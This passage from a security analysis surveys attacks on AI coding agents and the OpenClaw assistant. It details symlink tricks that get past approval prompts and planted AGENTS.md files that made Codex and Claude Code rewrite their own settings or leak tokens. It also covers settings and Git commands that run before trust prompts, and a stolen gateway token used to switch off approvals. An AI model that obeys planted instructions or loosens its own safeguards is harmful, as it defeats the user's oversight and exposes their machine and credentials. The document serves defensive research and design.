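*SymJack*, published in May 2026 by the AI security company Adversa AI, used such links to get past the user's approval. Its malicious repository contains an instructions file for the agent, some files that appear to be videos, and a link with a video's name that points to the agent's configuration. The configuration files are empty at first, so someone who inspects them after cloning finds nothing wrong. The instructions describe a documentation task and direct the agent to copy a video file to another folder.

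The agent asks for permission to run the copy command, and the prompt shows two harmless-looking file names. When the user approves, the operating system follows the link and overwrites the configuration with the supposed video, which is really a settings file that adds an MCP server. The next time the user restarts the agent, the server starts and runs the attacker's code.

The products' checks on sensitive files were in the agent's own editing tools, but the copy went through the shell. The approval prompt for the shell command displayed its text without resolving where the data would go. In the notation above, the user approved *n* and the system wrote to *r*(*n*). The model didn't examine the contents either, because copying a file does not require reading it.

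Adversa AI reported success against six agents. The vendors' responses come from its account, as of 27 May 2026.

| Agent | Version tested | What the prompt revealed about the link | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.128 | Nothing | Rejected as out of scope, but a later version changed the prompt |
| Gemini CLI | 0.43.0 | Nothing | Declined, since users would be attacking themselves |
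| Cursor CLI | 2026.05.20 | Nothing | Declined as a duplicate of an earlier report |
| Copilot CLI | 1.0.51 | A warning if the link led outside the project, without the final target | No reply yet |
| Grok Build | 0.1.216 | Nothing | No reply yet |
| Codex CLI | 0.133.0 | Nothing | Declined, since the user approves the copy |

Google and OpenAI relied on the user's approval, and the attack does require the user to clone a hostile project, trust it and accept a command. But the prompt didn't disclose that the command would change the agent's configuration, a fact that would have led most people to refuse. The approval is better evidence that the user agreed to copy a video than that they agreed to change the configuration. Adversa AI argues that a malicious code contribution could trigger the same sequence without anyone's approval on a build server that trusts its workspace and approves tool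 calls automatically.

Anthropic's change was only partial. Adversa AI writes that Claude Code now shows the real destination, but its own comparison of versions 2.1.128 and 2.1.129 doesn't fully support this. The newer version strongly warns users before a write to their global configuration file, and it names the project's settings folder when a command would reach it. For the project's MCP file, it warns that the file is sensitive but still displays the link's path instead of the target's. Adversa AI sells security services for agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but it published harmless demonstration repositories that others can run.

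Showing the resolved path would also not be enough if the link could change between the check and the write. The program has to write to the file it resolved even if the link changes, or rely on operating-system isolation to block the final write.

Links can also cause the agent program itself to write to the wrong place. In an Anthropic advisory reproduced in Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code*, a command inside the sandbox could create a link that pointed outside the workspace. Claude Code's main process, which ran without the sandbox, later followed the link and wrote to the outside location. Another Anthropic advisory, in GitLab's database, describes how a malicious repository could combine links with Git's separate working folders to overwrite files in the user's home directory, including a shell startup script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. A complete *P* therefore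 has to include files that are unrelated to agents but that some program will execute.

### One agent editing another's settings

Developers often use several agents on the same project, and each keeps its configuration in or near the project folder. When Rehberger reported the Copilot flaw, he warned that an agent could also overwrite other agents' settings. An agent that protects its own settings file may treat another product's as ordinary text.

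Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* demonstrated an attack that uses two agents. Hostile text takes over one agent, which changes the other's settings so that the second can run arbitrary code. The second agent can then loosen the settings of the first. Each product might pass a test on its own, because the weakness exists only when both are installed. Microsoft decided that the issue was not severe enough for an immediate fix, although Rehberger wrote that its team might look into better mitigations.

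No single vendor can easily stop a compromised agent from changing other agents' settings. A vendor that kept a list of those agents' settings files would have to update it whenever a competitor released a product or moved a file. Visual Studio Code's broader rule about dotfiles avoids some of that work, since many agents keep their settings in dotfiles, but it will also interrupt harmless edits. It also cannot stop a compromised agent that is a different program with its own rules.

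### Forever Security's tests with planted instructions

By October 2026, the technique had appeared outside demonstrations. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes an AGENTS.md file that the company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. Coding agents recognize files with that name as project instructions. This one was written to make Codex install a malicious npm package, which Forever's software blocked. Nobody knew how the file had got there, but a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval.

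Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The researchers opened Codex in the trusted folder and gave it a task, which could be anything. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package. The settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, in any project.

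Most tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The planted file was 13 kilobytes long and consisted mostly of dull engineering guidelines. Its length mattered because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, with instructions to save a settings change that would send the agent's requests to a server the attacker controlled. The file described this server as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code complied in about half of the attempts. Each redirected request carried the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account without running any code on the machine. In about a fifth of tests, they also ran code within the same session by getting Claude Code to start a helper agent that connected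 through their server.

The two rates can't be used to rank the products, because the files and requested changes were different, although Forever's researchers said that Claude was much harder to fool. Help Net Security does not report the number of attempts, the versions and models, or the approval and sandbox settings. The approval settings matter most for Claude Code, which normally prompts a person for approval before making such a change. If a tester approved each request, the 50% figure measures how often the model proposed the edit. If no prompt appeared, the path protection also failed.

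Forever's other figures come from its own customers, about half of whom run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. The article does not report that anyone else has repeated the tests, and it quotes no response from OpenAI or Anthropic. Forever's researchers think neither company has anything to patch, since an agent that follows the instructions file in its folder is working as designed. That is a fair description of reading the file but is less convincing for the settings change, because a program can block the change or submit it for approval whatever the instructions contain.

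## From July 2025: repository settings applied before the user agreed

In the attacks on Copilot, Amp and Codex, the agent first had to change a settings file. A repository can also already contain malicious settings when the user opens it, and then the user's main protection is the trust prompt. The prompt helps only if the program waits for the user's answer before applying those settings. From July 2025, researchers found several coding agents that started programs or contacted servers while the prompt was still on the screen, or before it appeared.

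Claude Code has the most detailed record. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws found by the pair at Check Point Research, a security company's research group, and reported to Anthropic between July and October 2025. All three begin with the settings file that a team shares through its repository. Donenfeld and Vanunu argue that reviewers rarely read this file as carefully as code because they consider it metadata.

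### Hooks: a prompt that left out the main risk

Hooks were a new feature when Donenfeld and Vanunu tested them. They added a hook to a project's settings file, set it to run at the start of a session, and opened the project. Claude Code asked whether they trusted the files in the folder. They expected a second question about the hook, because according to the prompt the program might execute files "with your permission", and it normally asked before each shell command. Instead, the hook ran as soon as they chose to proceed, and opened a calculator. They then used a hook to gain remote control of a test machine.

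The order of events was correct here, because the hook waited for the user's answer. The problem was the question, which led people to expect more questions. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's advisory, also attributes the flaw to an insufficient startup warning, and the fix was a clearer warning. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* lists every version before 1.0.87 as affected.

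### MCP servers that started behind an open prompt

The new warning mentioned that commands in the project's MCP file might run. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought this would make it much harder for attackers to get a user's consent, so they looked for an attack that didn't need it.

Claude Code had two settings that approved MCP servers in advance, one for all of a project's servers and one for servers on a list. A team could use them to give every new member the same database or GitHub tools without any setup. But the project's own settings file could contain these approvals, so a repository could approve its own servers. When the researchers started Claude Code in such a project, the server's startup command ran immediately and opened a calculator on top of the trust prompt, which they had not yet answered.

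GCVE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) gives 1.0.111 as the fixed version. MCP servers now wait for the user's approval even if the project's settings have already approved them.

### An API key sent to an address in the repository

A project's settings file could also set environment variables, including one that determines where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Donenfeld and Vanunu set that variable to a proxy on their own machine to watch the traffic. Before they could answer the trust prompt, Claude Code had sent several requests, which seemed to contain file names and recent commit messages from the repository. Every request also included their full API key, which gives access to a paying account.

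An attacker could put their own server's address in the repository's settings and wait for someone to open the project. The repository didn't have to start a program, so a check on commands would not have caught the theft.

A stolen key could also expose other people's work. Anthropic lets developers group keys into workspaces, and all keys in a workspace share its stored files. Users can download files that Claude's code-execution tool creates but not files they uploaded, so the researchers asked Claude to copy an uploaded file with that tool and then downloaded the copy. An attacker could also delete the team's files, add new ones or use up its credit.

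Anthropic fixed this flaw by delaying all of Claude Code's requests until the user answers the prompt. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions before 2.0.65 as affected. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, the fix changed when the address takes effect but still let a project set it. Codex instead ignores any address a project sets.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Anthropic's publication | Affected versions |
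|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks ran after an unclear prompt | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6, 29 August 2025 | Before 1.0.87 |
| MCP servers started before the answer | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | CVE-2025-59536, 3 October 2025 | Before 1.0.111 |
| API key sent before the answer | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | CVE-2026-21852, 21 January 2026 | Before 2.0.65 |

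The dates are from Check Point's timeline, and the last fix date doesn't quite fit the version numbers. Nizry, a researcher at the code-analysis company Sonar, reports in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that Anthropic had patched other flaws in version 2.0.71 by 16 December. Version 2.0.65 should have come out before then, so it is safer to rely on the version number than the date.

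### What a clearer warning can and cannot fix

In the hook flaw, an attack from a hostile folder succeeded if the user accepted the trust prompt, but refusing blocked it. The prompt's old wording made users less likely to refuse by suggesting that more questions would follow, so Anthropic changed the wording to make refusal more likely.

In the other two flaws, the attack succeeded with probability 1 because the action ran before the prompt. Even a user who refused every unfamiliar folder had their machine compromised or their key stolen. Moving the action after the prompt reduced the probability to 1 − *q* and made it matter how well the prompt explained the risk.

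An automated test can confirm that no server starts before the user answers, but to find out whether a warning works, developers have to watch people read it. A warning may also fail because people are in a hurry. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* compared four agents, and in all of them the prompt preselected the answer that grants trust, so users could grant it by pressing Enter once.

The table below compares the two startup sequences. The faulty one combines mistakes from several 2025 versions of Claude Code, and the corrected one puts the same actions in the order the fixes imply.

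| Step | Faulty startup | Corrected startup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the user's and the project's settings and merge them | Read managed and user settings, and parse the project's settings without applying them |
| 2 | Run Git and other programs to inspect the folder | Look for the folder in the user's own record of trusted folders |
| 3 | Start MCP servers that the project has approved for itself | If the folder is not in the record, show the trust prompt and explain what the project could run |
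| 4 | Send requests, with the API key, to the address that the project chose | If the user refuses, discard the project's settings and start nothing from the folder |
| 5 | Show the trust prompt | If the user accepts, apply the project's settings |
| 6 | If the user accepts, run the project's hooks | Inspect the folder, run hooks and start the MCP servers that the user has approved |
| 7 | Wait for the user's first request | Contact the model's server and wait for the user's first request |

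Anthropic corrected the order one feature at a time, and after the first two fixes some features still ran before the trust prompt. Nizry found that a project could name a script for Claude Code to run when it needed an API key, and that Claude Code ran this script at startup, before the prompt. One kind of hook could also run before the prompt, although Check Point's hook had waited for the user's answer. Version 2.0.71 fixed both problems.

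BeyondMachines' *Command injection flaw in OpenAI Codex CLI enables silent remote code execution* describes a related flaw, in which configuration files inside a project could make Codex run commands. Vanunu found the flaw with Isabel Mill, also of Check Point Research, and OpenAI fixed it in version 0.23.0.

### Startup queries that ran a project's code

An agent also runs other programs as it starts, and these may read their own configuration from the same folder. Even if the agent applied none of its own settings until the user answered, it could still run hostile code because one of those programs applied configuration from the repository.

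Claude Code checked the version number of Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, before showing the trust prompt. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), this harmless-looking check was enough to make Yarn load plugins, or even a different copy of itself, specified in the project's configuration.

Claude Code also read the user's email address from the repository's Git configuration and inserted it into a shell command. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59041* (2025), an attacker could replace the address with text that the shell would treat as a command. Version 1.0.105 fixed the flaw by validating and escaping the address.

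Many Git settings name a program to run, so Git causes more trouble than either of these cases suggests. One names a file-system monitor, a helper that reports which files have changed so that Git does not have to search for them. When another program uses Git to check the repository's status, Git starts whatever helper the repository's configuration names.

Code editors had this problem before coding agents did. Nizry points out that the same kind of status query let attackers bypass the trust prompts in Visual Studio Code before version 1.63.1 and in the JetBrains editors before 2021.3.1. Claude Code had the same flaw because it ran the status query before showing its trust prompt.

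Version 2.0.34 of Claude Code stopped making that query before consent, but Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still made five other Git queries. The first attempts to exploit them failed for incidental reasons. Git can start a separate program to display long output, but only in an interactive terminal, and Claude Code was capturing the output. Git can also start an external program to compare files, but Claude Code had asked only for the files' names. Nizry eventually succeeded with Git's commit signature settings, which can name the program that checks signatures. Claude Code blocked this attack in version 2.0.71.

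In most of these attacks, the attacker has to deliver the whole folder, for example through a synchronized drive or as an archive, because an ordinary clone doesn't copy the local Git configuration. An archive passes Git's 2022 ownership check once unpacked.

### Manifold Security's eight flaws in seven agents

In July 2026, Manifold Security found a flaw in Cursor's command-line agent that could be exploited from an ordinary clone. The flaw was in a feature that gives the agent a separate working copy of the project. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that a repository could run any command before the trust prompt appeared, and outside the sandbox even when the user had turned it on. Manifold reported the flaw on 20 July, and three days later Cursor changed what the agent does before the prompt. Cursor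 then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory, so organisations that manage their own updates had no official notice that they needed this one.

On 1 September 2026, Manifold published a wider set of findings under the name GitSpawn. Hyrax's *GitSpawn* (2026) lists eight flaws in seven command-line agents, four of them still unpatched that day. The agents ran Git as they started, and Git executed a command named in the repository's own configuration, before any prompt and with all the rights of the developer's account. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* explains that the agents run Git to learn which project they are in and which files have changed.

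The security company Grith lists Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code, Goose, Grok Build and Hermes among the affected agents and traces all eight flaws to the file-system monitor setting. Grith tested one hostile configuration with Git 2.43.0. The attacker's command ran with Git's normal settings and with a 2022 protection that stops Git from automatically using certain repositories hidden among another project's files. The command failed only when the caller blanked the monitor setting. Grith writes that Claude Code does this on every call, yet also lists it as affected. Presumably Manifold found a call without the safeguard or tested a version that lacked it.

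OpenAI published its own records of Git flaws in Codex. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) covers the file-system monitor in the command-line and desktop products. The monitor ran outside Codex's sandbox because the sandbox restricts only commands that the model requests, and here the Codex program itself called Git. OpenAI classified the flaw as external control of a system or configuration setting, a category that MITRE created in 2006.

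The other two records concern only the desktop product. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) describes how opening a workspace could start a program that Git uses to convert file contents, without a trust prompt, a command approval or any involvement of the model. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) covers Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at particular events and are separate from an agent's hooks. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590*, Codex's automated Git operations "trusted" the repository's choice of folder for these scripts.

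OpenCVE lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10 for the file-conversion flaw and 7.3 for each of the other two. That gap looks too wide, because the file-conversion flaw also requires the user to obtain and open a specially prepared folder, and the attacker gains the same rights on the machine in all three cases.

OpenAI fixed the command-line product in version 0.131.0, more than three months before it published the CVE record. Adversa AI was already testing version 0.133.0 by 27 May. The delay gave people time to update before the details became public, but during that time organisations that had held back the update could not learn from a CVE record which fix they were missing.

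Another flaw lets a repository supply its own program under Git's name, which Cursor then runs. When a project loads, Cursor looks for Git in several places, including the project folder. The security company Mindgard reported the flaw in December 2025 and published the details in July 2026. Cursor still had no patch at that point, according to The Hacker News (2026). Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, thought it more likely that Cursor had asked Windows for "git" without a full path and left the operating system to choose where to search.

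| Product and flaw | When the repository's program ran | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, status query | Before the trust prompt | Fixed in 2.0.34 |
| Claude Code, signature-checking program | Before the trust prompt | Fixed in 2.0.71 |
| Cursor's command-line agent, separate working copy | Before the trust prompt | Changed on 23 July 2026, with no advisory |
| Cursor on Windows, search for Git | While the project loaded | No patch as of July 2026 |
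| Codex command line, file-system monitor | During the collection of Git data, with no approval prompt | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Codex Desktop, file-system monitor and Git's event scripts | During automatic Git operations | Fixed in 26.519.22136 for macOS and 26.519.21041 for Windows |
| All seven agents in GitSpawn, including Codex | Before any prompt | Four of eight flaws unpatched on 1 September 2026 |

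### Turning off Git's dangerous settings one by one

An agent that needs to run Git before the user consents can try to override each dangerous setting when it makes a query. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix*, published on 2 October 2026, shows how this approach failed in a desktop Git program for developers who work with AI assistants. Its programmers had blocked four ways for a repository to run commands through Git, but they had not blocked another that a comment in their source code named.

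The remaining route used filters, which are programs that convert a file's contents before Git stores or compares them. A repository can assign a filter to particular files and give it any name, so a fixed list of forbidden settings cannot cover every filter. When a user viewed the changes in an affected file, Git ran the attacker's filter twice, once for each side of the comparison.

GitLab reported the fault to the maintainers on 27 August, and they released fixes on 30 September in Studio version 2.21.0 and npm package version 1.39.3. GitLab found similar flaws in several other widely used coding agents but is withholding their names until patches are available. GitLab sells security tools and so has a commercial interest in such findings, but the maintainers accepted this report.

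GitLab recommends that programs that have to inspect an untrusted repository find and override every relevant setting on every Git call, including the filters the repository defines. A safer option is to read the stored file contents without Git's conversion step and compare them inside the program. This takes more work, and in a project that depends on filters, the result can differ from what Git would show.

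GitLab also describes a way around the delivery problem. A user may have cloned a repository normally, without any hostile Git configuration. If an attacker then uses injected text to take over an agent on the same machine, the agent can write that configuration into the clone. The next tool to query Git runs the attacker's command, even if that tool is a different product with a carefully designed trust prompt.

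### Repositories that could skip the question

A startup sequence can be in the right order and still fail if the repository's settings affect whether the trust prompt appears. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) reproduces a March 2026 Anthropic advisory about such a case. Claude Code set the session's permission mode from all the settings files, including the repository's, before checking whether to show the trust prompt. If the repository's settings selected the mode that skips approval prompts, Claude Code skipped the trust prompt too, and the user started in the most permissive mode without seeing any prompt.

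The simplest fix is to read the project's chosen mode only after deciding whether to ask the user to agree. A stronger fix is to stop the project from choosing that mode at all, as Claude Code has done since version 2.1.257. The repository then couldn't select the mode even if a later change to the startup code reversed the order again.

Corgea's *Claude Code* describes another flaw, CVE-2026-40068, in how Claude Code recognized folders that the user had already trusted. Git lets several working folders share one repository, and each extra folder contains a file that points to the shared data. Claude Code used this file to decide whether a folder belonged to a trusted project, but did not check that the file was genuine. A hostile repository could therefore point to a project the victim had trusted before, and Claude Code would skip the prompt and run the repository's hooks. The attacker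 had to know or guess the trusted project's location, which is easier if many people keep a popular project in the same place.

In both cases, the program relied on evidence from the repository to decide whether to trust it. The program should instead use a record that the repository cannot write to, and it must look up the folder in that record by its real location on disk.

### A rule for the time before consent

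The flaws all break the same condition, which can be stated in terms of what the program does before the user agrees. Let *R* be the contents of a folder that the user has not yet trusted. Let *X*(*R*) be everything the program does before consent that has an effect outside itself: the processes it starts, any further processes that those start, the addresses it contacts, and whether it shows the trust prompt. If *R*₀ is an empty folder, the startup is safe when

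*X*(*R*) = *X*(*R*₀), for every possible *R*

The program may still read *R* and list the project's hooks and MCP servers in the trust prompt to show the user what accepting would allow. But the contents of *R* must not change what the program runs, which servers it contacts or whether it prompts the user.

The MCP flaw broke this condition by letting the repository add a process, and the address flaw broke it by letting the repository change where a request was sent. In the Git flaws, the agent made the same query whatever the folder contained, so a log of the agent's own commands would have looked normal. The difference was in the program that Git started, so *X* has to include processes started by other processes.

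Before the user consents, a program should parse untrusted settings only as data. It should not start any process they name or send credentials to any address they specify. It also should not search the project folder for its own helper programs, because the repository could contain a different program with the same name, as in Mindgard's attack on Cursor.

Developers can check part of this automatically by opening an empty folder and a hostile one, then comparing the processes and network connections. Nizry's work on Claude Code began with a similar log of the files Claude Code opened and the commands it ran before the trust prompt. Such a test can find violations but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every possible *R*. For example, a test whose hostile folder used only the file-system monitor would have missed the signature-checking route in version 2.0.50. If the agent makes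 no Git queries before consent, developers don't have to predict which setting an attacker will use.

The corrected program starts more slowly. Claude Code's early requests seem to have prepared the session while the user was still reading the prompt, and the corrected program has to do this work afterwards. In a headless run, a program that follows the rule must ignore the project's settings for the whole run unless the operator approved the folder beforehand.

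## From February 2026: safety controls switched off through management interfaces

Some agents also accept new settings over the network while running, through a control-plane API. Anyone with a credential the API accepts can turn off protections with ordinary, valid requests. They don't need a hostile repository or a user's answer to a trust prompt.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, shows why an agent has a management interface. It reads and sends messages in its owner's chat accounts and can run commands on their computer. A central program called the gateway runs continuously and connects the chat accounts, the model and the owner's devices. The owner, who may be on a phone or another computer, needs to be able to add an account, approve a command or change a setting without logging in to the gateway's machine and editing a file. OpenClaw's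 *Control UI* describes a web page, served by the gateway, where the owner can chat with the agent and edit the approval policy, the MCP servers and the main configuration file.

Other agents have similar interfaces. In Docker's agent, a client can choose the safety mode through an API when it creates a session, or change the mode partway through.

If a credential lets its holder both use the agent and change its settings, the holder can loosen the settings first and then do whatever the new ones allow. The 2025 agents that could edit their own settings files could do the same.

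*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The gateway's connection interface accounted for 121 of them, more than any other part, and also had the most findings of high or critical severity. These counts partly reflect where researchers chose to look, but attackers also have good reason to target the gateway, because it controls access to everything connected to it.

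### CVE-2026-25253: a stolen token that could turn off approvals

On 1 February 2026, the security company depthfirst published an attack that needed only one visit to a malicious web page. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes these steps:

1. A victim who has signed in to the Control UI visits the attacker's page. The page opens the Control UI in another window, through a link that gives the attacker's server as the gateway's address.
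2. The Control UI saves the new address, connects to it at once and sends the victim's stored token.
3. The attacker's page, still running in the victim's browser, connects to the real gateway and signs in with the stolen token.
4. Through the API, the page turns off approval prompts and moves command execution out of the container and onto the machine itself.
5. The page asks the gateway to run a command, which runs without a prompt.

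The attack took milliseconds and required no typing or approval from the victim. The token carried rights to administer the gateway and manage approvals, so in the fourth step the gateway carried out the requests as it would have for the owner. That step didn't exploit any flaw in the approval system or the container.

According to depthfirst, most users set the gateway to accept connections only from the same machine, so someone connecting from the internet could not use a stolen token. But the attacker's page runs in the victim's browser, which is on the same machine as the gateway.

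Browsers limit this kind of access through the same-origin policy, which restricts how a page on one site can interact with another site. The policy doesn't cover WebSockets, the two-way connections that OpenClaw's gateway uses. For these, the browser sends the server the address of the site that opened the connection, and the server must accept or reject it. OpenClaw's gateway accepted connections from any site. Binding the gateway to the local machine didn't keep the token there either, because the Control UI sent it over an outgoing connection.

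OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the severity 8.8 out of 10. Since the fix, users must confirm a new gateway address before the Control UI connects to it. depthfirst advised users to replace any token that might have leaked. Anyone whose gateway had been attacked also needed to check its settings, because an update doesn't undo changes an attacker has saved.

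### What the patch left in place

The confirmation blocks one way of stealing the token but doesn't reduce what an attacker can do with a stolen one. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), published in July, describes another leak, in which a model could specify a local address and OpenClaw would send gateway credentials to it. This attack was narrower because the attacker needed a program listening on the same machine.

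OpenClaw's later documentation, *Operator scopes*, divides the gateway's powers more finely, with separate permissions for reading, writing, handling approvals and administration, among others. OpenClaw calls these permissions scopes, but they belong to a credential and are unrelated to the settings scopes that determine where a value comes from. Changing the configuration requires the administration permission. A device that asks for more permissions than it already has must wait for a new approval, and the person approving it can't grant permissions they lack.

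| Part of the attack | Later protection | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The token leaves the browser | The user confirms a new gateway address | Other leaks, such as the one published in July 2026 |
| The token can change settings | A device can hold a token without the administration permission | The shared gateway token or password still gives full operator access |
| An unknown client connects | New devices usually need approval | The gateway automatically approves browsers on its own machine |
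| Commands leave the container | An administrator can assign people a role whose new sessions must run in a sandbox, whatever the other settings are | This applies only to people with such a role |

The gap in the second row matters most because the shared token is the simplest way to set up a gateway. The automatic approval in the third row applies to connections from the same place as depthfirst's page, so the gateway depends on its other checks to keep out a hostile page connecting from there.

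OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends the broad access. One gateway serves one person or a team whose members trust each other, and everyone who signs in as an operator counts as trusted. People who don't trust each other should run separate gateways. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, since its owner must be able to change any setting. But the gateway can only check the token, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. Trusting the owner therefore doesn't justify storing a token with full rights in the browser they use for everyday browsing.

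According to the same document, commands run on the gateway's machine without approval prompts by default when there is a single trusted operator. In February, depthfirst had described the default as prompting before dangerous commands. Under the default in the later document, a thief with the token would have no prompts to turn off.

### CVE-2026-28473: approving a command through the chat

Separate permissions protect an action only if the gateway checks them on every route to that action. In OpenClaw, a client with the write permission could send messages to the agent but needed the approvals permission to approve a pending command. The gateway enforced this requirement for direct requests.

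The owner could also approve a command by typing a special instruction in the chat. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026), the gateway carried out this instruction through an internal client with higher privileges, so the permission check passed even when the person who typed it had only write permission. That person could ask the agent to do something dangerous and then approve the request themselves.

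Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. Let *R* be the permissions of the client that made the request and *I* those of the internal client. The gateway checked whether *I* included the approvals permission, but it should have checked

*R* ∩ *I*

With *R* = {read, write} and *I* = {read, write, approvals, administration}, the intersection is {read, write}, and the gateway would refuse the approval.

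The flaw affected versions before 2026.2.2. Miggo's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* describes the fix, which makes the chat instruction check the permissions of the client that sent it. For anyone who couldn't update, the advice was to withhold write-only tokens from untrusted clients or turn off text commands. NVD (2026) received the CVE record on 5 March, about two weeks after the advisory.

The maintainers had repaired one chat instruction, but others had the same fault. OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* describes one that changes who may message the agent. A client with only write permission could save such a change through the chat, although the gateway allowed only administrators to make the same change by direct request. Version 2026.3.24 fixed this. A report in GitLab's database lists related advisories for two more chat instructions, one of which changes the configuration.

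In July 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (2026) described another bypass. The gateway could treat a message from a client with limited permissions as if it came from an outside chat service, and so skip the checks for approvals and administration.

These repeated flaws are a reason to put the permission check in the code that makes the change, and to pass the original requester's permissions along with every request. Developers then can't forget the check when they add a new chat instruction. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation to an agent's management interface.

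### CVE-2026-45001 and CVE-2026-45006: settings the guard had missed

An attacker without a credential could also reach OpenClaw's settings through the model. The agent had a gateway management tool that let an owner change settings by asking in conversation. Only sessions with the owner's authority could use the tool, but hostile text can influence the model during such a session, so a guard was needed between the model and the settings that protect the owner.

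OSV's *CVE-2026-41349* (2026) describes an early failure in which a model could turn off approval for commands without the user noticing. Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a copy of the maintainers' notes, dates the fix to 27 March 2026. The maintainers decided that their trust model did not excuse the flaw. Their policy is to reject reports that show only prompt injection, but here the model had crossed a boundary that the program was meant to enforce.

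Two further flaws followed in April, described in OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) and OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026). The guard used a hand-maintained list of settings that the model must not change, and OpenClaw gained new settings faster than the developers added them to the list.

| Flaw | What a manipulated model could change | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-41349 | Whether commands needed approval | Version 2026.3.28 |
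| CVE-2026-45001 | Sandbox policy, plugins, gateway sign-in and encryption, hook routing, MCP servers, network and file protections | Version 2026.4.20, with a longer list of forbidden settings |
| CVE-2026-45006 | Other settings for running commands, proxies, forwarding credentials, telemetry and operator policy | Version 2026.4.23, with a list of permitted settings |

The April flaws were dangerous partly because one hostile message could change a setting that stayed in effect after the conversation ended and the gateway restarted.

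The severity ratings are hard to reconcile. OSV's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026) gives 6.0 out of 10, while OSV's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026) gives 7.7. The maintainers rated the first flaw medium because an outsider couldn't use it to take over the gateway directly, and the second high because the guard was the explicit boundary between the model and the operator, but both reasons apply to both flaws. An organisation that postponed medium-severity updates would have left its sandbox policy open to change by a manipulated model.

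Version 2026.4.23 let the model change only a few settings for prompts, the choice of model, and whether the agent waits for someone to mention it in a chat. The program rejected every other change before it reached the gateway.

The design in OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* removes the tool's ability to write configuration. The agent instead requests changes through a separate helper, which converts each request into one of a set of defined operations. In a restricted session, a person must approve the change. In a session with full access, which is the default, permitted changes go ahead without a prompt, although other tool and sandbox restrictions still apply. OpenClaw recommends denying the management tool to any agent that handles untrusted content. Most personal assistants do, since they read messages from other people.

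### What happens when developers add a setting

The second April fix was better than the first because it used a list of permitted settings instead of a list of forbidden ones. A model can still change any dangerous setting that a forbidden list omits, but under a permitted list it can change a dangerous setting only if the list includes it.

Suppose an agent has five settings: reply style, choice of model, approval policy, sandbox and MCP servers. The last three belong to *D*. The developers write both lists correctly, so either guard lets the model change only the reply style and the choice of model. The next version adds two settings, but nobody updates the lists. One is a proxy address, which could send the agent's traffic through an attacker's server, and the other is a harmless choice of reaction emoji.

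| Setting | With the forbidden list | With the permitted list |
|---|---|---|
| Reply style, choice of model | Model can change it | Model can change it |
| Approval policy, sandbox, MCP servers | Blocked | Blocked |
| Proxy address (new) | Model can change it | Blocked |
| Reaction emoji (new) | Model can change it | Blocked |

Each list now has one mistake. Users will soon report that the permitted list blocks the emoji setting, but they may never notice that the forbidden list exposes the proxy address. Saltzer and Schroeder expected this difference between the two kinds of list. Sudo's developers switched from a forbidden list to a permitted one in 2007.

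The risk from a forbidden list grows with the product. If developers forget to list a new dangerous setting 5% of the time, and each omission is independent, the chance that they have exposed at least one after adding twenty is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With a permitted list, the same forgetfulness exposes none of them.

The first April fix also had to cover per-agent settings, which could override the general ones, and changes to single list entries. A permitted list blocks even paths that its authors never considered, so they don't have to identify every path to the same protection, as they would with a forbidden list.

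A list of permitted settings can still fail if an entry is too broad. An entry that permits "all settings for this agent" would also cover a sandbox setting that developers later add to that group. A separate control, described in OpenClaw's *Configuration — tool policy*, avoids this problem for tools. The deployment's owner must name each tool a model may use and, if a tool has several actions, each permitted action. The program rejects wildcards and groups, and the policy changes only when the gateway restarts. The control is optional, and without it the older tool rules apply.

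Settings that a model is allowed to change can also do harm. A manipulated model that can rewrite its own prompt settings could store hostile instructions there for later sessions. It couldn't use those settings to turn off approvals, so the program would still check its later actions.

### One policy file for a whole fleet

An organisation with many agents may keep their rules in one file so that an administrator can update them all at once. An attacker who can edit that file can weaken every agent's rules with a single edit.

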